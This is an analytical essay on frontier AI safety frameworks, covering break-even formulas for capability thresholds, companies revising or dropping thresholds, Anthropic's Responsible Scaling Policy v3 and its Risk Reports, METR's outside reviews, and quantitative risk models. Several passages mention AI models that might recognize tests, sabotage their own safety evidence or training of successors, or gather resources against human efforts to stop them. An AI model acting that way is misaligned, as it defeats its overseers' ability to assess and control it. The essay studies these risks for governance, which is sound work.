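The formula assumes that the safeguards work, and it counts their cost as a loss only when the company did not need them.

Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million and a missed danger costs $950 million. The break-even probability of danger is 50 / (50 + 950), or 5 percent. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of danger should adopt the safeguards, even though they will probably prove unnecessary.

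The difficulty is that nobody knows H. With C still at $50 million, the answer moves a long way.

| Cost of a missed danger (H) | Act if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 20% |
| $950 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $200 billion | 0.025% |

If the company can assign rough probabilities to these figures, it should use their probability-weighted average. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that H is $200 million and a 10 percent chance that it is $10 billion. The average is $1.18 billion, and the break-even probability is about 4 percent. A company that used only the likelier figure would wait until the probability of harm reached 20 percent. Uncertainty about the size of the harm can therefore be a reason to act earlier, provided the high estimate is large enough.

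A company that cannot estimate every term in the formula can solve for the break-even value of the missing one. If it thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the model is dangerous, acting makes sense when the harm, H, is above roughly $1.6 billion. Its staff then need to agree only on whether the harm would exceed that amount, which is easier than agreeing on a figure.

Precaution can go too far if a company overestimates H, the expected damage from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. With H at $200 billion, as in the last row of the table, the company would have to act on a one-in-4,000 chance that a model was dangerous, and hardly any capable model would pass. Most dangerous models would not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. If the chance of a $200 billion disaster from such a model were one in 1,000, H would be $200 million and the break-even probability would be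 back at 20 percent. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues criticized companies for considering whether a harm was possible but neglecting how likely it was, an omission that can make thresholds too strict.

C also varies, depending on the response. With H at $950 million, a $1 million round of extra testing is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 0.1 percent, while a halt that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only above 51 percent. The same 3 percent suspicion therefore justifies the tests but not the halt. This is the best argument for a series of provisional thresholds with increasingly costly responses, and it makes false alarms much less of a worry.

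The company bears nearly all of C, while most of H falls on other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the $950 million, its own break-even probability would be 34 percent instead of 5 percent. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and deep uncertainty, and a company could use this formula to make a guess look rigorous. The formula is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two experts who read the same test results may reach opposite conclusions because one assumes a much larger H.

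### Thresholds that harden or disappear

A provisional threshold could become permanent because staff have built tests and safeguards around it, even if somebody chose the number in a hurry. Or the company could quietly drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

Hardening is a risk, but it is not inevitable. US regulators once had separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, each set at 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which simplified licensing and left the overall limit about the same.

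Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. The timing does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but they did not constrain the company.

Google DeepMind's changes were milder. Its threshold for AI research had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. In September 2025 the company removed that figure and referred only to acceleration over "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

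Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, made the same complaint about Anthropic's precautionary release of Opus 4, objecting that the company had once promised to define its next level, ASL-4, before it had a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had removed that promise from its policy by the time it released Opus 4.

Supporters of early thresholds can reply that a company could write safeguards into a provisional threshold to keep it from becoming permanent by default. With a scheduled review, somebody would have to defend the number again on a known date. An expiry date would go further, because the threshold would lapse unless the company renewed it.

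Several frameworks already schedule repeat testing or review. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored required new tests at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. It was the only policy to get full marks for testing frequency. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft committed to reviewing its framework every six months, and G42 committed to a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Most of these schedules cover model testing or compliance with the policy, and do not require the company to justify each threshold again. No published framework appears to give a threshold an expiry date.

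An expiry date could also make matters worse if the threshold lapsed automatically, because a company could then drop it by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the threshold in force until the company published a decision to confirm, change or retire it, with reasons. California's SB 53 already comes close to requiring such reasons. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

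That makes it harder for a company to abandon a commitment quietly, but the company can still do so openly. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally and explained its reasons at length.

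## The case for replacing preset thresholds with argued risk assessments

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise offer a third view of how to handle risks that are hard to measure. On this view, nobody can say years in advance which test result should trigger which safeguard, and a company that tries may bind itself to the wrong rule. The company should keep thresholds as reference points but focus on regularly publishing arguments about how much risk its models pose and why it is going ahead with them.

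Anthropic (2026) gave the official reasons when it announced the new policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a longer and blunter defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He describes the change as fixing design flaws and says he had pushed for it for about a year.

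### What changed and what stayed

GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It keeps four thresholds, and for each one Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

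| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Expertise that lets a well-funded team develop novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
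| AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and better red-teaming | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

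In the second row, the company's plan falls well short of its recommendation. Anthropic thinks that a model able to help develop novel weapons would probably call for security around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Its plan for that threshold promises only ASL-3 protections, which the company designed to stop less capable attackers.

The recommendations ask for a strong argument instead of a list of controls because Anthropic no longer thinks it can specify the right tests and safeguards in advance. Karnofsky compares the idea to drug regulation, in which a company has some freedom in how it makes its case. But a drug regulator can reject the case, and no equivalent body yet judges these arguments.

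Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

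For everyday work, Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In February, for example, it set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters, by January 1, 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing its results with those of the bounties. Karnofsky believes that ambitious but achievable goals like this get more work done than requirements that staff think nobody can meet.

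### The grey zone

A risk is in the grey zone when the evidence can show neither that it is low nor that it is high. Anthropic argues that because its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly and easily, it can no longer point to failures on those tests as evidence that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high.

The company then needs evidence that takes longer to gather. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but says the results remain ambiguous and that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. Nine months later, in February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

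Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act too. But "we can't rule this out" turned out to be a weak message. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that companies would reach a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

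The slowness of studies matters less here than Anthropic suggests. If a trial finds that last year's model gave novices dangerous help, this year's stronger model very probably does too, so the result is still useful. A reassuring result does go out of date, so delay makes it hard to show that a new model is safe, but it does not explain why Anthropic failed to convince anyone of the danger. The ambiguous results explain more of that failure, as does the audience's growing interest, by Anthropic's account, in competitiveness and growth.

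A threshold can still trigger the company's own safeguards despite the grey zone. Anthropic reports that it could implement the ASL-3 measures at reasonable cost and that it built better filters because of the policy. Karnofsky doubts that the company would have protected its models as well without something very like the old policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. These accounts are good evidence for the precautionary thresholds that the rewrite moved away from.

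### Pressure on the people who judge

The old policy attached much heavier consequences to its higher thresholds. Anthropic had not fully defined these consequences, but people generally understood that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Its leadership saw a reasonable chance of building models that reached those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar.

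Anyone who judged that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been telling the company to stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself and thinks it made honest assessment harder.

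This account comes from one insider who wanted the policy changed, but employees rarely publish such claims about how their company judges its own products, which makes it more believable. A note in Anthropic's policy log also fits his account. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Pressure can more easily affect subjective assessments.

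Anthropic found a sensible way around the problem for that model. Crossing the threshold would have required it to publish a case about the risks of misaligned behaviour, but it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Whether the model had crossed the threshold therefore mattered much less.

Instead of reducing the consequences, a company could let someone with no stake in the result make the decision, as Koessler and colleagues hoped regulators would. The pressure also doesn't always determine the decision, as OpenAI's finding on Astra showed.

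### How a Risk Report works

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all the company's publicly deployed models and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

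For each threat model, Anthropic sets out what its models can do, how they tend to behave, which safeguards it has, and how well those safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk, says whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The company must also report noteworthy departures from the practices it described last time and any Roadmap goals it missed.

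The reports distinguish between absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models. Anthropic may conclude that the industry-wide risk from AI is high and still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. In that case, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too.

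An argued risk assessment is a series of claims that support a conclusion. The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. Readers can reject one claim and work out how much of the conclusion depends on it, which they cannot do with a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

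Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. In a full review, reviewers see a version with almost nothing removed and comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

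Karnofsky says the bar for requiring outside review is high because such review is high-stakes and experimental. The company gives sensitive information to reviewers it has made credible, and it would struggle to answer an unfair verdict without revealing private details. He concedes that the requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability.

### What the first reports concluded

Anthropic has sought outside reviews, mostly from METR, that its policy did not yet require. The reviewers have tended to agree with the company about the level of risk but criticize its case for that conclusion. Anthropic reports that in a 2025 pilot, METR and an internal team both agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

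The first full Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key domain since its release.

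METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the same model was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both reviews, METR relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer can reasonably use such evidence, but a company has to decide on a release without it.

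In an August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that another disclosure in the report was more serious: for eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats. Most of that period fell under the old policy, whose firmer promises did not prevent the gap. The new reporting requirement at least made the gap public.

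METR and Anthropic came closest to disagreeing over automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The public report had said that AI was speeding up progress "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of only the public version would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic did.

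Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The terms of review have also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

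On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The rule on outside review applies to reports that cover a model past the threshold, so on a literal reading Anthropic could have met the threshold without having to get an outside review.

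The episode gives some support to the claim about pressure, because a company that faced no automatic halt was willing to announce that it had crossed its own line. But the wording of the August public report suggests that the temptation to present a close call as comfortable remains even when the consequences are lighter.

### What the critics object to

Some people had understood the old policy as a firm promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and considered the rewrite a meaningful breach of that promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had stated clearly in the old text when it would pause, and that whether it might change the text was a separate question. The commenter answered that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change the terms whenever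 it likes.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. He points out that the policy always allowed for revision, and says that "anytime" hardly describes a change that took a year of effort. That effort shows the promise had some force inside the company, but it is less comforting to outsiders who relied on the promise, since they had no say in whether Anthropic kept it.

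The same commenter had warned Anthropic staff that protecting the weights from state-backed hackers was not achievable, and says that almost all of them dismissed the warning. Anthropic then withdrew the requirement before any model triggered it. If a company can fail to prepare for a threshold and then remove it, its competitors learn that they needn't prepare either. Karnofsky replies that the requirement came from an abstract idea of what would make the risk low, with too little thought about what was achievable, and that it left staff choosing between long shots and hoping the deadline would not arrive. He is probably right that an impossible target motivates people badly, but that is a reason to set a better target, and Anthropic's new plan for the highest threshold doesn't commit it to any fixed level of security.

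A more general worry is that a flexible argument can justify almost any decision. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, warning that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Karnofsky goes further and admits that the text doesn't require a company to write a good report. He expects pressure to come from outsiders who compare companies' published reports.

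METR's reviews show that this can work to some extent, since METR found mistakes and Anthropic agreed to changes. But heavy redaction makes the comparison much harder, and a bad review has no automatic effect. Under the 2025 rule, an unclear result led to stronger safeguards, whereas when METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, Anthropic had to improve the report. The Trust could apply more pressure by requesting reviews, but it had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz thought in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at least do so next time.

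### Two arguments that can come apart

One argument for replacing preset thresholds with argued risk assessments is that tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The other is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development, and governments show little interest in making everyone stop.

Anthropic relies on arguments instead of test scores because measurement is poor, but competition is the reason it no longer promises to stop when it lacks a good argument. Even with a perfect test for automated research, Anthropic would still refuse to promise a pause on its own, because its rivals could carry on. If the tests stayed as poor as they are but Anthropic had no close rival, its policy already says it would delay until it had a strong argument for safety.

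Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second. They would want Risk Reports much like Anthropic's, but with a rule that a company may not release a model until an independent judge finds its argument adequate.

The political argument is also open to dispute. Karnofsky expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. The commenter who objected to the broken promise concluded from the same political facts that conditional commitments had failed, and that people worried about AI should campaign for measures that slow it down directly, such as legal liability or limits on building data centres. Karnofsky answered that he had seen even less support for those measures, and that the practice of testing models and adding safeguards had changed how companies behave and made some later laws possible.

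By November 2026, Anthropic's leadership had moved somewhat towards restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development but argues for slowing it down. He proposes legislation that would include outside audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Anthropic did this nine months after giving up its promise to pause, so a company with a flexible policy can evidently still take a costly step. However, pausing releases does not stop development, and a rival that interprets the same evidence differently remains free to continue both.

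## How specific a threat model must be before a threshold can be set

Companies can read the same evidence differently because they disagree about how much they need to know before committing to a threshold. OpenAI wants a causal pathway to severe harm before it sets a binding threshold for a domain. Anthropic set its first autonomy threshold while it was still working out what the threat was. Four difficult domains have now been through several rounds of revision, which gives some evidence about whether setting a threshold early helps.

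### The parts of a threat model

A fully specified threat model answers seven questions:

- Who or what would cause the harm?
- What money, skills and equipment do they have?
- Which steps must they complete?
- Which of those steps stops them today?
- What could they achieve without the AI system?
- How bad would the result be?
- What could an observer see that would show AI had removed the obstacle?

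The list is only an aid to reading published thresholds, and no developer has adopted it as a standard.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons answers nearly all seven questions. The actor is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The team must get from design to deployment, and what stops it today is the need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is the best AI of 2023, and the harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The sign of danger is a model that can replace the specialist, but Anthropic doesn't name a test for that ability.

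Anthropic's earlier wording was less detailed. In March 2025 the company described a related threshold as the ability to substantially improve what a moderately resourced state programme could develop. This specifies the actor but not the obstacle a model would help it overcome, so a tester would not know which kind of help to look for.

The obstacle matters because help with the other steps raises the attacker's chance of success very little. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of completing each of four and a 1 percent chance of completing the fifth (all figures invented). The chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7 percent. If a model makes the four easy steps certain, the chance of success rises only to 1 percent. If it instead raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50 percent, the chance of success rises to 33 percent. A test of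 the easy steps would show a large improvement in the first case and none in the second. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method from cyberattack research that takes account of this. Researchers pick representative attacks, find the most critical steps, and measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

The four domains differ in which answers are missing, judging by what OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

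| Domain and developer | Who or what causes the harm | What limits it today | Published sign that AI has removed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication, OpenAI | The model, on instruction or on its own initiative | Not stated | Exploratory examples only |
| Manipulation, OpenAI | People running influence campaigns, among others | Not stated | None |
| Nuclear weapons, OpenAI | Someone trying to avoid detection | Classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment | None |
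| Automated AI research, Anthropic | Left open, since faster progress could bring many threats sooner | How fast human researchers can work | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, or models that can replace the research staff |

### Autonomous replication: a trigger that became a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed the trigger to a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, would not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

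The tests were also provisional. Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the policy's "placeholder" autonomy tasks with others that it thought better measured a model's ability to do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The new tasks may well have been better, but a model that can do an afternoon's work for a software engineer is useful to almost everybody, and nobody had set out how that skill would lead to a catastrophe.

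Six months later, OpenAI moved replication to its Research Categories because it considered the threat model immature. Its definition of replication illustrates the problem. A model qualifies only if what it can do adds up to severe harm, but the definition leaves out how the model would cause that harm. A tester would therefore have to show that the model can cause severe harm to show that it has the capability. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to part of the idea in its tiers for loss of control. One example in the top tier is a model that can gather resources and expand its capacity while people are actively trying to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

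Anthropic now has a more specific threat model in a neighbouring area. In the near term, its sabotage threshold mainly concerns AI systems inside AI companies. These systems could interfere with how the company trains their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Unlike the 2023 trigger, this threat model includes an actor, a place and a route, and it lets an investigator check how much access the systems have.

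### Manipulation: one company's threshold and another's open question

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in its legal compliance document and defined it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the document's other three domains but not for this one, for which it says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach.

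OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. A model's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches, through which accounts, and what else they are reading, none of which a laboratory test can measure. But monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and a company cannot use it to judge whether its next model will be much more persuasive.

Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm at severe scale. This describes the effect and roughly how bad it would be, but doesn't specify who would do the manipulating or what prevents them now.

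The two companies seem to disagree less about the evidence than about how much a threshold can leave unspecified. A threat model could specify more, for instance by assuming that a small political group currently lacks the staff to hold thousands of long personal conversations at once. The sign of danger would then be an AI model that changes people's decisions about as often as a trained canvasser does, at a price the group can afford. Researchers could test that, although they would still have to estimate how many changed decisions amount to severe harm.

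### Nuclear weapons: a known pathway and hidden evidence

The obstacles to building a nuclear weapon are much better understood, and OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. But it has no way to tell, from outside a classified setting, whether a model has removed one of those obstacles.

More detail in the public threat model would not solve this. If a group is held back by a lack of fissile material, an AI model that explains the physics better may hardly change the risk, for the same reason that help with the easy steps did little in the earlier calculation. OpenAI's definition partly accounts for this by covering help with gaining access to a nuclear threat as well as developing one. But a company without the classified information cannot tell how close a given answer comes to giving help that matters.

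A government laboratory could run the tests and tell the company only whether the model had crossed the threshold. The threshold could then be binding even if the public and most of the company's staff never saw the evidence. OpenAI's plan to strengthen safeguards in consultation with US government bodies is a step toward this arrangement. In May 2026, however, OpenAI was still describing nuclear threat models as a subject for research and discussion with national security officials, in much the same words as a year before. Google DeepMind's combined threshold for all CBRN weapons puts nuclear weapons under a binding rule, but the rule doesn't give the company access to the evidence.

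### Automated research: a threshold that kept changing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, in the same revision that demoted replication. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 rewrite described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

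Readers found that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the first. The policy illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The "effective scale-up" is then 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because each year's growth multiplies the last, the result is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

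The rate of progress is the number of normal years of progress made in one year, or log(scale-up) / log(9). Better research tools mostly improve the algorithms, so the example should also cover a year in which computing power grows at its usual pace.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth in computing power | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective scale-up | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
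| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Twice the normal pace | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Three times the normal pace | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to meet the threshold. Even if doubling researchers' output doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the overall rate would rise by only half, and Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. A company that in good faith read the threshold as a doubling of researchers' output would therefore declare it crossed much sooner.

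The July revision dealt with a different case. Suppose the yearly scale-up would have fallen to 3-fold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been, yet outsiders see an ordinary year. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, and Anthropic reasons that if the slowdown and the speed-up keep offsetting each other, the trend may well continue at the same pace.

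That reasoning is coherent, but if the cause of the slowdown went away, growth in this example could jump from 9-fold to 81-fold with no warning from the threshold. The revision also narrowed the definition as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. This looks less bad because the company announced four months later that it had met the threshold. It could do so based on forecasts because the definition counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

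The models also meet the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Such a replacement is easier to picture than a rate of progress but hard to test without trying it.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement is far more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. One of its two tests is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the terms of Anthropic's example, a full year at that speed would bring a 9⁵-fold scale-up, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time it appeared the company would have had months of very fast progress. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier notice. OpenAI's threshold requires a halt, while Anthropic's requires only security projects, monitoring and reports,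 so it makes sense for Anthropic's to apply earlier.

Both companies have binding thresholds for faster research, though neither traces how it would lead to a particular catastrophe. A threshold apparently doesn't need a complete causal account if it measures something that would make many dangers arrive sooner.

### Turning threat models into numbers

The main proposal for making threat models testable is to quantify each part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that frameworks built on capability thresholds never measure the risk, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it. They propose multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

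The researchers chose nine types of cyberattack, broke each into steps, and estimated the yearly damage with little or no use of AI. They then chose two public hacking benchmarks as indicators and asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation drew many values from the resulting ranges and combined them into a distribution of possible damage.

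In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase. This matters for thresholds because modest increases compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴). A test that measured only the chance of success would capture a small part of that increase.

The numbers depend heavily on judgement, however. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between, but for only one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also more certain, especially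 about highly capable AI, where the humans disagreed most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

The experts' estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. Better tests of models would do little to narrow the first three ranges. Published figures at least let experts see where they disagree, which they can't do from a phrase like "significant uplift".

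*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, which is also intended for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. So far it has been applied to cyberattacks, where many past incidents provide data. For loss of control, there would be almost no baseline data, so experts would have to guess nearly every number.

### How a Bayesian network links evidence to a threshold

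A January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley tackles the last part of the problem, which is how to get from scattered evidence to a judgement about a threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The method has six steps:

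1. Write the threshold in words. Their sample describes AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or that shifts the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically.
2. Break it into variables, called nodes, such as how convincing AI-written messages are. Each node has a few possible states.
3. Draw arrows from causes to effects.
4. Attach probabilities. A node with causes needs one for every combination of their states.
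5. Calculate the probability of the final outcome, and recalculate it when new evidence arrives.
6. Decide which probability is intolerable.

Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal information or get into a system. They gather figures that could inform the nodes. In one experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked on messages that AI had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts and well above the 12 percent for traditional attacks. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages with no false alarms. Observed phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, though these counts don't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

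Jackson and colleagues draw a network that ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, but they present it as an illustration and do not calculate the probability of crossing a threshold. A smaller version shows how such a calculation would go. Assume that AI writes 20 percent of phishing emails and that filters miss 10 percent of all of them (both figures invented), and use the click rates from the experiment. The chance that a given phishing email gets a click is

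0.10 × (0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.12) = 0.0204, or about 2 percent.

If AI comes to write 80 percent of the emails, the chance rises to 4.6 percent. If defenders then adopt a filter that misses only 2.75 percent, as in the detection study, the chance falls to 1.3 percent, below its starting level even though attackers use AI far more. The network also allows inference from effects to causes. In the first case, if an employee has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the email is 0.108 / 0.204, or 53 percent, up from 20 percent before the click was known.

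Almost every step involves expert guesses. Experts help choose the nodes and arrows, and any cause they leave out has no effect on the answer. They also supply probabilities where data is missing. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each guess as equivalent to a number of observations, with a higher number when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert puts a success rate at 30 percent, and field data later shows 20 successes in 40 attempts. If the guess counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is (3 + 20) / 50, or 46 percent. If it counts as 100, the estimate is (30 + 20) / 140, or 36 percent. An overconfident expert's guess can therefore outweigh the data for a long time.

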